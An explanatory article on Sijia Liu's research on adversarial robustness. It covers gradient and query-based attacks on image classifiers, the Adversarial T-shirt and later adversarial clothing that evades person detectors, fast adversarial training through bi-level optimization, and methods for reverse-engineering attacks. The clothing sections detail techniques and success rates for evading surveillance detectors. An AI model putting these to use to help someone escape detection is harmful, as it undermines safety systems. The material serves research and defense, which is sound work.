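# Sijia Liu's research on adversarial robustness and bi-level optimization

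## Attacks as optimization problems, up to the Adversarial T-shirt (2017–2020)

Sijia Liu is a computer scientist at Michigan State University who studies optimization for machine learning, especially how an attacker can make a trained model fail and how a developer can prevent it. He studied electrical engineering at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, received his doctorate from Syracuse University in 2016, and was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan for fifteen months. He worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab from January 2018 to December 2020, and his early attacks on image recognition date from those years. According to his curriculum vitae, he moved to Michigan State in January 2021 and was promoted to associate professor in July 2025. He leads the OPTML research group there. His Michigan State page gives his long-term aim as "Making AI systems safe and scalable".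 A more recent page from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of AI research, lists machine unlearning (removing chosen data or abilities from a trained model) as his first topic, ahead of adversarial robustness.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. For digital images, the attacker usually has a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. A common budget is 8/255 of the pixel's range, which most people would not notice. Finding the right change is an optimization problem nearly identical to training. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights θ to lower the loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong the model is, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

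The standard tool for this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(xₜ; θ), y)) )

Here f is the model, y the correct label and α the step size. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the magnitude, so each pixel moves by exactly α. The projection Π then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps.

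Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence around this attack. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it as it learns, and they wrote it as a min-max problem, in which one side minimizes a loss that an opponent is maximizing:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

δ is the perturbation, the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε keeps each of its entries within the budget, and E is the average over the training data. In practice, PGD computes the inner maximum for each batch of images, and an ordinary training step on the attacked images then updates the model.

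The worst δ changes whenever θ does, so it isn't obvious that θ can be updated with δ held fixed. Madry and colleagues relied on Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient at the inner maximum, with δ held fixed, is a descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem assumes continuously differentiable functions and an exact maximum. Real networks trained with a few steps of PGD satisfy neither condition, though the adversarial loss did fall steadily in their experiments. Researchers then measure the trained model's standard accuracy, the share of clean inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs it classifies correctly. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy but lowers standard accuracy somewhat. It also requires the attacker and defender to use the same loss, a restriction that Liu's group later removed by moving to bi-level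 optimization.

### Attacks without gradients, and on several models at once

PGD needs the gradient, and so it needs the model's weights. The survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, calls this a white-box attack and contrasts it with the black-box case, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and read the model's predictions. Much of Liu's early work concerned optimization under the black-box restriction, known as gradient-free or zeroth-order optimization. The basic trick is to replace the gradient of a function F by an estimate made from two queries:

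g = (d/μ) · ( F(x + μu) − F(x) ) · u

The vector u is a random direction of length one, μ is a small step and d is the number of input values. The difference between the two query results measures the slope along u, and averaging over many random directions gives approximately the full gradient. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so probing each separately takes 3,073 queries for a single step. Using random directions instead saves queries but gives a noisier estimate. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed such methods and their applications. The same year, Liu and another group of co-authors extended the approach to min-max problems in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

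*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which Liu co-authored, used min-max optimization to design attacks. Until then, it had been used mostly for defense. Suppose one perturbation has to fool four classifiers at once. The obvious method is to run PGD on the average of the four losses, but that average can be high even if two classifiers fail badly and the other two are not fooled. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead gave each classifier a weight. An inner maximization shifted weight towards whichever classifier was currently hardest to fool, while the outer problem adjusted the perturbation.

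On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, averaging did well against two of the four classifiers and much worse against the other two. Under the ε limit, the attack success rate, counting only images that fooled all four classifiers, was 48.17% for averaging and 90.16% for min-max. MNIST is one of the easiest tests in the field, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about larger models. The min-max approach was still useful beyond MNIST, and a year later it was used in the Adversarial T-shirt.

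### The Adversarial T-shirt

An attacker who edits pixels needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. A physical attack changes the object being photographed and is not limited by the budget ε. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, provided a printer can produce it and it still works when photographed, wherever the camera is. By 2020 researchers had fooled classifiers and detectors with spectacle frames, stickers on stop signs and, in work by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), a square of printed cardboard that hid its holder from a person detector.

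All of those carriers are rigid. When someone tilts a board, the camera records the same pattern shifted, scaled or seen in perspective, and an attacker can account for those few changes in advance. Cloth wrinkles as a person walks, so the distances between neighbouring parts of the pattern change from frame to frame. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out to model this deformation in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. Kaidi Xu of Northeastern University led the paper, and Liu was one of its MIT-IBM authors.

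To record how the cloth folded, they printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it, and used camera-calibration software to find the points where the squares meet. These points formed an 8 by 16 grid when all of them were visible. They marked four corners of the shirt by hand in each frame, used these to line up one frame with another, and paired each checkerboard point with its nearest neighbour in the other frame to track where that spot of cloth went.

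Thin plate spline mapping fills in the rest of the shirt. It gives the displacement of any pixel p, separately for the horizontal and the vertical direction, as

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms describe shifting, stretching and shearing of the whole cloth. The sum adds local warping, in which each matched point p̂ᵢ moves the pixels around it. Solving a linear system gives all the coefficients, so each pair of frames produces a reusable transformation that describes one real deformation.

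To design the pattern, Xu and colleagues simulated how it would look when printed on a shirt and filmed. They warped a candidate pattern with a recorded deformation, converted its colours to those the fabric would show (using a regression fitted to 960 printed colour samples), pasted it over the shirt in a video frame, and randomly varied scale, brightness, contrast and blur. The attack loss was the highest "person" score among the detector's boxes overlapping the wearer. They minimized its average over all frames and random draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation, plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. At λ = 1 the pattern succeeded in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of physical ones, because a real camera blurs fine detail. They chose λ = 3, which lowered the digital success rate by eight points and raised the physical rate by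 six.

The researchers recorded their data with an iPhone X. They had 40 checkerboard videos with 2,003 frames, and the appendix assigns 30 of the videos to training and 10 to the digital test. For the physical test, they printed the finished patterns on white shirts and filmed another 24 videos with 928 frames, some with people and places absent from the training data. They attacked two common detectors, YOLOv2, which finds objects in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Both detected more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes at the threshold used. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found the ordinarily dressed person nearby, which ruled out cases where the detector had stopped working altogether.

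| Detector | Pattern on the shirt | Digital | Indoor | Outdoor | New scenes | Physical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Earlier cardboard patch | 24% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| YOLOv2 | New pattern, no cloth model | 48% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| YOLOv2 | New pattern, with cloth model | 74% | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | Earlier cardboard patch | 22% | 15% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
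| Faster R-CNN | New pattern, no cloth model | 34% | 27% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN | New pattern, with cloth model | 61% | 50% | 42% | 48% | 47% |

The main comparison on YOLOv2 is 57% against 18%. The middle rows show that cloth modelling accounted for 20 points of that 39-point gain, and for 21 of the 33 points gained on Faster R-CNN. Xu and colleagues put the loss from digital to physical tests at around 10%, but their figures support that only indoors. The shirt lost an average of 17 points against YOLOv2 and 14 against Faster R-CNN, and outdoors it lost 27 points against YOLOv2.

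For a shirt that works on both detectors, they adapted the weighted attack of the year before:

min over δ, max over w, of Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − 1/N‖² + λg(δ)

Here φᵢ is the average attack loss on detector i, the N weights w are non-negative and sum to one, and g is the smoothness penalty. The parameter γ controls how far the weights can move from equal. At γ = 0, all the weight goes to the detector with the highest loss, so the pattern is designed purely for the worst case. As γ goes to infinity, the weights become equal and the method reduces to plain averaging. With two detectors, the inner problem has a simple solution, w₁ = ½ + (φ₁ − φ₂)/(2γ), cut off at 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues used γ = 1, so losses of 0.7 and 0.3 would give weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

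In the digital test, the shirt made by averaging succeeded 60% of the time against YOLOv2 but only 32% against Faster R-CNN. Min-max raised the Faster R-CNN rate to 47% and lowered the YOLOv2 rate to 53%. This helps an attacker who doesn't know which of the two detectors is running, because the worst-case success rate rises by 15 points, but it hurts one who is fairly sure it is YOLOv2. Both methods did worse than designing a shirt for a single detector, which succeeded 61% of the time against Faster R-CNN and 74% against YOLOv2.

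Such a compromise is needed because a shirt designed for one detector worked on the other in only 10 to 13% of frames, which is the paper's biggest weakness. The old cardboard patch also transferred at 10%, so the new method lost its entire advantage when the detector changed. Angle and distance also limited the shirt, which worked up to about 20 degrees off centre and 4 metres away. At 30 degrees part of the pattern turned out of view and success fell sharply, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not resolve the pattern. Success was 32% when the wearer sat down, because the body hid part of the print, compared with 63% for running in place. A hand over the shirt could also defeat it. Busy backgrounds did much less harm, with success still at 54% at a crowded crossroads.

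Evading detection in 57% of frames may not be enough to hide a person, because a camera that records someone walking for several seconds collects dozens of frames, and a guard needs only one good detection.

### Later adversarial clothing

Later work first addressed the problem of viewing angle. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed a repeating texture in which any visible piece works by itself, so that the camera always sees an effective piece as the wearer turns. When people turned full circles 2 metres from a camera, a T-shirt made of fabric with this texture evaded YOLOv2 in 77% of cases, averaged over detection thresholds, compared with 89% for a dress and only 29% for a skirt.

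They also retested the 2020 pattern by pasting it flat onto a public set of pedestrian photographs. It only lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 1.000 to 0.744, while the cardboard patch lowered it to 0.352, reversing the ranking Xu and colleagues had found. Hu and colleagues point out that the T-shirt pattern was trained on a different, private dataset, and that pasting it flat doesn't test how well it handles folds. Each pattern seems to beat the other under the conditions it was designed for, which is a reason to distrust any single ranking in this field.

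Later work used three-dimensional body models. In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) trained textures on a neural model of the human body that can take poses nobody filmed. With pose variation switched off, their rerun of the T-shirt method had a 61% success rate on the Faster R-CNN-type detector it targeted, the same as in 2020, and about 15% on the newer YOLOv8. Across varied poses, its success rate fell to between 8 and 13% even on the detectors it targeted, while their own method reached about 90%. Some of that gap exists because their texture covers more of the body. On the Faster R-CNN-type detector, it succeeded 23% of the time when confined to the upper body and 84% when it also covered the arms and thighs.

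Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) addressed the objection about single frames in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. They optimized a shirt, trousers and hat over whole walking sequences, using a physics simulator for the cloth instead of the checkerboard. In 200 real video clips, the outfit evaded YOLOv3 in 86% of frames and YOLOv8, which it wasn't designed for, in 84%. In 40% of clips, the detector failed from beginning to end. Without the cloth simulation that share fell to 2%, so modeling how cloth deforms improved the attack, as it had with the cruder thin plate spline.

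Success rates against current detectors vary more than the headline numbers suggest. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several clothing attacks in simulation, all designed on Faster R-CNN. Against YOLOv9, the repeating texture of 2022 succeeded 12% of the time, UV-Attack 5%, and a well-known camouflage design from 2023 less than 1%. Their own pattern reached 56%, but a version designed on YOLOv8 reached only 14%. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that combine an ordinary camera with a heat camera. In digital tests, their clothing beat a version of YOLOv11 98% of the time and transferred to seven other detectors at rates from 38 to 87%.

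*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) assembled camouflage from small learned tiles and tested it on ten detectors, including YOLOv13 and YOLO26. A pattern designed on YOLOv8 transferred to YOLO26 with a 63% success rate, compared with transfer rates of 10 to 13% in 2020. In rendered scenes, success stayed above 95% at every horizontal angle but fell with distance, from 96% at 3 metres to 61% at 9. Random camouflage with no optimization went undetected in nearly half the side views, so a high success rate from the side is weaker evidence for an optimized pattern than it seems. Repeating the 2022 pattern over the whole outfit raised its success on YOLOv5 from 39% to 97%, level with *AdvTiles*, so much of the apparent improvement in algorithms over six years comes from covering more of the clothing.

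Adversarial clothing can still evade detectors that have added defences. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed one shirt and one pair of trousers against an ensemble of defended detectors. This was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defences it faces. When two actors wore the clothes and turned in circles, the clothes evaded an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96% of images and each of nine defended versions in at least 64%.

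One of the nine detectors had undergone adversarial training against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. In the digital test, its average precision for people was 94% when they wore a random texture and 6% when they wore an adversarial one. It had learned to withstand tiny changes anywhere in the picture, but a printed outfit makes large changes in one place. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, nobody had yet developed adversarial training to protect detectors against physical attacks.

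## Adversarial training recast as bi-level optimization (2021–2024)

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, even against the small pixel changes it handles best. With a seven-step PGD attack, each weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Liu co-authored, mentions a team that used 128 graphics processors to train this way on ImageNet, a very large photo collection. The paper proposes Fast-BAT, a method that needs less computation.

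### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Attacking with a single gradient step reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made this work with a method now known as Fast-AT. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes one signed gradient step of 1.25ε (10/255 for a budget of 8/255) and clips the result back to the budget. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, then takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

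However, one-step training can fail abruptly. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses, often within a single epoch, while accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply. Accuracy on clean images does not reveal the failure. In *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with Fast-AT for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best checkpoint classified 41% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. The final checkpoint scored 0%, although accuracy on clean images had risen from 73% to 84%.

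A single step finds a strong attack only if the loss is close to linear across the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that Fast-AT's random start does not solve the problem at larger budgets. It helps only because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. They found the same failure even in a network with one layer and a few filters. They proposed gradient alignment, which adds a penalty when the loss gradient at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at a random point nearby. Fast-AT with this penalty is called Fast-AT-GA.

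Researchers still disagree about the mechanism of catastrophic overfitting. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested an overfitted model trained at 8/255 against one-step attacks of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, so the model had mostly learned to resist particular step sizes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a backdoor, where a model overfits to a trigger pattern.

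### The bi-level form

A bi-level optimization problem contains the solution of a second one:

min over u of f(u, v\*(u)), where v\*(u) = argmin over v of g(v, u)

The upper problem optimizes over u, and the lower problem's solution, v\*, is the best v for that u. Min-max optimization is the special case in which the lower objective g is the negative of the upper objective f. In *General and Scalable Optimization for Robust AI*, a short statement for the AAAI conference, Liu (2023) argued that min-max optimization limits training against diverse attacks because it gives the defender and the attacker the same type of objective. With bi-level optimization, a developer can write a separate lower objective for each kind of attacker.

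For adversarial training, let T(θ, δ) be the training loss and A(θ, δ) the loss that the attacker minimizes. The problem becomes

min over θ of E[ T(θ, δ\*(θ)) ], where δ\*(θ) = argmin over allowed δ of A(θ, δ)

Changing the weights θ now affects the training loss in two ways, directly and through the attacker's response:

dT/dθ = ∂T/∂θ + (dδ\*/dθ)ᵀ · ∂T/∂δ

The factor dδ\*/dθ, the implicit gradient, measures how the best attack shifts when the weights change. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the direct term, ∂T/∂θ, and omits the product that follows it, the implicit term.

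### How Fast-BAT works

Zhang and colleagues began by asking which problem Fast-AT actually solves. Their answer was a bi-level problem with a simplified lower level:

δ\*(θ) = argmin over allowed δ of (δ − z)ᵀ sign(∂A/∂δ) + (λ/2)‖δ − z‖²

Here z is the starting point, where the attacker also evaluates ∂A/∂δ. The linear part replaces the attack loss by a straight-line approximation that keeps only the signs of the slopes, and the quadratic part penalizes moving far from z. Completing the square gives the solution

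δ\*(θ) = Π( z − (1/λ) sign(∂A/∂δ) )

which is exactly Fast-AT's attack, with step size 1/λ and a random z. A tiny change in the weights doesn't alter z, and it almost never flips a sign. The implicit gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the update reduces to Fast-AT's.

Fast-BAT removes the sign operation from the attack's gradient step. The attack becomes δ\*(θ) = Π( z − (1/λ) ∂A/∂δ ), which changes with the weights θ, so the implicit gradient term is no longer zero.

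Clipping makes this term harder to compute, because the projection Π has a kink wherever a pixel reaches its limit. Zhang and colleagues used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that hold at the solution of a constrained problem. One equation balances the slope of the lower objective against the pressure from the limits that the solution has reached, and another keeps each pixel at its limit on that limit. Differentiating both with respect to θ gives the implicit gradient, but the formula contains the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. They assumed that the attack loss contributes nothing to this matrix, since common networks are piecewise linear in their inputs. What remains is

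dδ\*/dθ = −(1/λ) · H · ∂²A/∂δ∂θ

H is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every pixel strictly inside its limits and a 0 for every pixel at a limit. The weights then follow the update

θ ← θ − α₁ · ∂T/∂θ − α₂ · (dδ\*/dθ)ᵀ · ∂T/∂δ

The zero-Hessian assumption seems harmless in practice. Computing the Hessian raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 48.83% to 49.13% at a perturbation size of 8/255, and made each epoch take about a third longer.

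A one-variable example shows both terms. Let T = θδ and A = −θδ, with z = 0, λ = 10 and a budget of 0.1. Before clipping, the attack is θ/10. At θ = 0.5, the attack δ\* is 0.05, and the direct term equals δ\*, so it is also 0.05. The attack grows by 0.1 per unit of θ, and T grows by θ = 0.5 per unit of δ, so the implicit term is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Omitting it would halve the gradient. At θ = 2, clipping reduces the attack from 0.2 to 0.1. A small change in θ doesn't change the clipped attack, so the implicit term is zero and the gradient equals the direct term, 0.1.

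### When the implicit term matters

The same example shows a weakness in the argument. The strongest attack within the budget is 0.1 for every positive θ, including θ = 0.5. The implicit term exists only because the quadratic penalty kept the attack short of this value.

This holds generally when the objectives are opposed and the attacker solves the inner problem exactly. A pixel at its limit stays there when the weights change slightly, and a pixel inside its limits must have a loss slope of zero, or the attacker could still increase the loss. Either way, the pixel contributes nothing to the implicit term. This agrees with Danskin's theorem, which Madry and colleagues had already used to justify leaving the term out. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that the limits on δ generally make the implicit term nonzero even when A = −T. That is true of their approximate attack, but their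 own KKT equations imply that the term is zero for an exact one. Any gain from the term therefore depends on a weak attacker, as in Fast-BAT, or on one whose objective is not simply the negative of the defender's.

When the losses are opposed and the attack is held fixed, the implicit term is the gradient of 1/(2λ) times the sum of the squared slopes ∂T/∂δ over the unclipped pixels. It pushes the model to be less sensitive to those pixels, much as a regularizer would. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that gradient alignment stayed almost as high under Fast-BAT as under Fast-AT-GA, even though Fast-BAT has no penalty to enforce it.

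It is unclear how much the term contributes. An exact gradient would use α₁ = α₂, but they set α₂/λ = 0.1α₁. At a budget of 8/255, they use λ = 255/5000, which makes α₂ about half a percent of α₁. They did not test α₂ = 0, which would have been the most informative comparison.

They also proved that Fast-BAT converges, a guarantee that Fast-AT and Fast-AT-GA lacked. The proof assumes that the training loss, with the attacker's response included, is smooth in θ, that the noise from small batches has limited variance, and that the step size is small enough. It allows the gradient estimate to be biased, since the implicit term multiplies two derivatives computed on the same batch. If the squared bias shrinks like 1/√T over T updates, so does the average squared gradient. If the bias is larger, training only gets near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point isn't necessarily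 a robust model. The proof also uses a single learning rate for both gradient terms, unlike the experiments.

Smoothness is the most doubtful assumption. In the example above, the slope of the training loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.1 at θ = 1, where clipping begins. In *Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2023), Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues, including Liu, showed that the upper objective is generally non-differentiable when the lower problem has linear constraints, and that adding a small linear perturbation makes gradient-based algorithms possible. In the example, such a perturbation would move the kink away from θ = 1. The group also proved convergence rates for convex and weakly convex upper objectives. *First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2024) called the group's result the best so far for this setting. Shen, Zhang and colleagues have since found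 a method that avoids the Hessian, which they present in *A Single-Loop First-Order Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained each model for 20 epochs and averaged the results over 10 runs. They tested with a 50-step PGD attack, restarted 10 times, and with AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks. The training and test budgets were the same. All figures except the times are percentages.

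| Method | Standard, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Standard, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39 | 45.49 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 21.83 | 12.49 | 23.1 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.71 | 47.27 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 26.01 | 17.97 | 75.3 |
| Two-step PGD | 81.97 | 44.62 | 41.73 | 68.04 | 24.30 | 15.40 | not given |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 | 48.83 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 27.69 | 18.79 | 61.4 |
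| Seven-step PGD | 81.43 | 50.63 | 47.05 | 61.55 | 31.11 | 22.99 | about 365 |

At 8/255, Fast-BAT's robust accuracy under PGD was 1.6 points higher than Fast-AT-GA's and 3.3 points higher than Fast-AT's, but its standard accuracy was 2.4 points lower than Fast-AT's. At 16/255, its standard accuracy was almost 10 points higher than Fast-AT-GA's and 24 points higher than Fast-AT's. Two-step PGD training reached practically the same standard accuracy without bi-level optimization, and Fast-BAT's advantage over it at 16/255 was 3.4 points of robust accuracy under either attack. On a wider network the comparison was more mixed, with Fast-BAT two points ahead under PGD and four points behind on clean images.

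Two-step PGD is also the natural comparison because Fast-BAT takes an attack step just to find its starting point z. Fast-BAT got the 27.69% in the table when that step was unsigned. When it started from random noise instead, as Fast-AT does, it suffered catastrophic overfitting, and its standard accuracy fell to 43.42% and its robust accuracy to 21.25%, close to Fast-AT's results. The implicit term was evidently not enough by itself to prevent the overfitting.

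Seven-step PGD was still more robust than Fast-BAT at both budgets, but it took six times as long to train. That ratio probably exaggerates the inherent difference in training time. Seven-step training needs roughly four times as many gradient computations as Fast-AT, but it took sixteen times as long in this comparison. In the later *FastAT Benchmark* by Pan and Yao (2026), which ran every method in one codebase, multi-step PGD training took 3.7 times as long as Fast-AT.

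Fast-BAT's improvement was smaller on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 2/255, where it reached 44.64% robust accuracy against Fast-AT's 43.43%. Catastrophic overfitting is less likely at such small budgets, so Fast-BAT had less of it to prevent.

### Pruning and rival formulations

Liu's group also applied bi-level optimization to model pruning, which removes weights from a network to make it smaller. In *Advancing Model Pruning via Bi-level Optimization* (2022), the upper problem chooses a mask that marks which weights to keep, and the lower problem finds the best values for those weights. Because each mask entry multiplies exactly one weight, the mixed second derivative in the implicit gradient reduces to first derivatives if curvature is ignored, so the method takes about as much computation as normal gradient training. Unlike the problem Fast-BAT addresses, pruning has no opponent,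 so min-max optimization would not describe it. Liu's group explained the general approach in a tutorial, *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023), and later applied it to machine unlearning in AdvUnlearn and BLUR.

Wang and colleagues also took a bi-level view of adversarial training, and explained catastrophic overfitting as a collapse of the lower-level problem. Once the model learns to defeat the one-step attack, further training on such attacks doesn't help it resist stronger ones. Their method, FGSM-PCO, mixes each new adversarial example with the one from the previous epoch. The more confidently the model classifies the new example correctly, the more weight the old one gets. They trained a large network 10 times with each method on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Fast-AT overfitted catastrophically in all 10 runs, Fast-AT-GA in 9 and FGSM-PCO in none. They didn't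 test Fast-BAT, and their method doesn't use an implicit gradient.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, gave a better reason for separate objectives. The attacker and defender both care about classification error, but it jumps between 0 and 1 and so gives no useful gradient. Both therefore optimize a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. This substitute is an upper bound on the error, so the defender limits the error by lowering it. An attacker, however, can raise the bound without increasing the error. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class at 40% and two wrong classes at 30% each, while another leaves the correct class at 45% and one wrong class at 55%. The attacker picks the first because its cross-entropy is higher, even though only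 the second makes the model answer incorrectly.

Robey and colleagues proved that this substitution removes all guarantees of the trained model's robustness. They gave the defender and the adversary separate objectives, obtained robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, and avoided robust overfitting, the slower loss of robustness that also affects multi-step training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, states that the two "must optimize different objectives" to keep those guarantees. This supports Liu's general position more strongly than Fast-BAT does, because it justifies separate objectives even when the attacker can solve its problem exactly.

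### Where fast training stands in 2026

Independent tests of Fast-BAT are hard to find. Pan and Yao's benchmark of more than twenty fast methods omits it. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with more than a dozen others, but not Fast-BAT.

An indirect comparison suggests that newer methods have overtaken Fast-BAT. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), a one-step method that reuses information from earlier training reached 46.79% accuracy under AutoAttack after 30 epochs, while Fast-AT-GA reached 43.06%. Zhang and colleagues had measured 43.24% for Fast-AT-GA and 45.19% for Fast-BAT after 20 epochs. Because the two Fast-AT-GA scores are close, the newer method is probably one or two percentage points better than Fast-BAT.

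Pan and Yao trained every model on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with the same mid-sized network and no extra data. Multi-step PGD with weight averaging had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 50.5%, and the three best one-step methods reached about 50% in roughly 40% of the time. N-FGSM, which is Fast-AT with more random noise and without a clipping step, scored 47.8% with almost no extra computation. Fast-AT averaged 43.1%, with large differences between runs. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2022 table, because longer training and weight averaging help every method. Scores on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, are even less comparable, because its leading models increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated training images.

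Zhao and colleagues reported 59.3% accuracy for their one-step method under 50-step PGD, but testing with PGD alone can make a method look more robust than it is. One method in Pan and Yao's benchmark had 51.5% accuracy under PGD and 38.3% under AutoAttack.

Catastrophic overfitting may also matter less for developers who fine-tune an existing model. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that plain one-step training remained stable at 8/255 during fine-tuning. In one comparison, adding gradient alignment took 51% more time and gave no extra robustness.

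## Inferring an attacker's changes and tools from an image (2022–2024)

Even with seven-step adversarial training, about half of CIFAR-10 images were misclassified under attack, so developers have to expect some attacks to succeed. From 2022, Liu's group published work on reverse engineering of deceptions (RED), which means inferring an attacker's changes, aims or tools from the attacked input. Detecting an attack is easier because it requires only a yes-or-no answer, and a rough measure of how unusual an image looks can be enough. A RED method has to estimate the perturbation and use it to infer the image's true class, the region the attacker exploited or the model the attacker used. A detector can run first and pass the images it flags to the RED method.

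The *RED* programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the group. DARPA wants software that automatically identifies the "toolchain" behind an attack (the tools and processes that produced it), as well as large databases of known toolchains. The programme covers falsified images, video, audio and text that deceive people, as well as attacks on machine learning. DARPA says this information may help identify an adversary, but many attackers use the same public software, so identifying the tools does not by itself identify a person.

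### Estimating the perturbation

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, proposed a method called CDD-RED, short for class-discriminative denoising. A denoising network D takes the attacked image x′ and estimates the clean image x. Subtraction then gives the estimated perturbation:

δ̂ = x′ − D(x′)

Gong and colleagues first trained D to minimize the pixel difference between its estimate D(x′) and the clean image x. The victim model (the model against which the attacker computed the attack) assigned both images the same class only 42.80% of the time.

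Pixel error is a misleading measure because a classifier responds to some small changes far more strongly than to others. Suppose an attack raises the wrong class's score by 10, when any increase above 3 would fool the model. A denoiser that removes 60% of the change from every pixel brings the image much closer to the original, but the remaining 40% still raises the score by 4, so the model still misclassifies the image. Conversely, an estimate can have a larger pixel error that hardly affects the classifier.

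CDD-RED therefore also compares the predictions of a fixed classifier f, a standard network called VGG19. Its training loss is the average of

‖D(x′) − x‖₁ + λ · [ CE( f(D(x′)), f(x) ) + CE( f(x + δ̂), f(x′) ) ]

The first term is the pixel error, and CE, the cross-entropy, penalizes a mismatch between two predictions. The first CE term compares the classifier's predictions for the estimated and true clean images. The second tests whether adding the estimated perturbation to the true clean image fools the classifier in the same way as the real attack. Only researchers can make this second check, since an investigator doesn't have the clean image. The weight λ is 0.025.

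During training, Gong and colleagues also cropped and padded the images and used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. These operations move pixels without changing their values, so the perturbation moves with the picture, whereas blurring or recolouring would damage the perturbation. In the prediction terms, they used only transformations that left the classifier's decisions unchanged.

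Matching the clean prediction alone is not enough to recover an attacker's perturbation. Liu and his co-authors showed this by running PGD in reverse to push attacked images back to their true class. With 20 steps, this restored the clean prediction for 99.80% of images, but the estimated perturbation reproduced the attacked prediction for only 4.80%. CDD-RED, which was not told the true class, restored the clean prediction for 83.20% of images and reproduced the attacked prediction for 97.40%.

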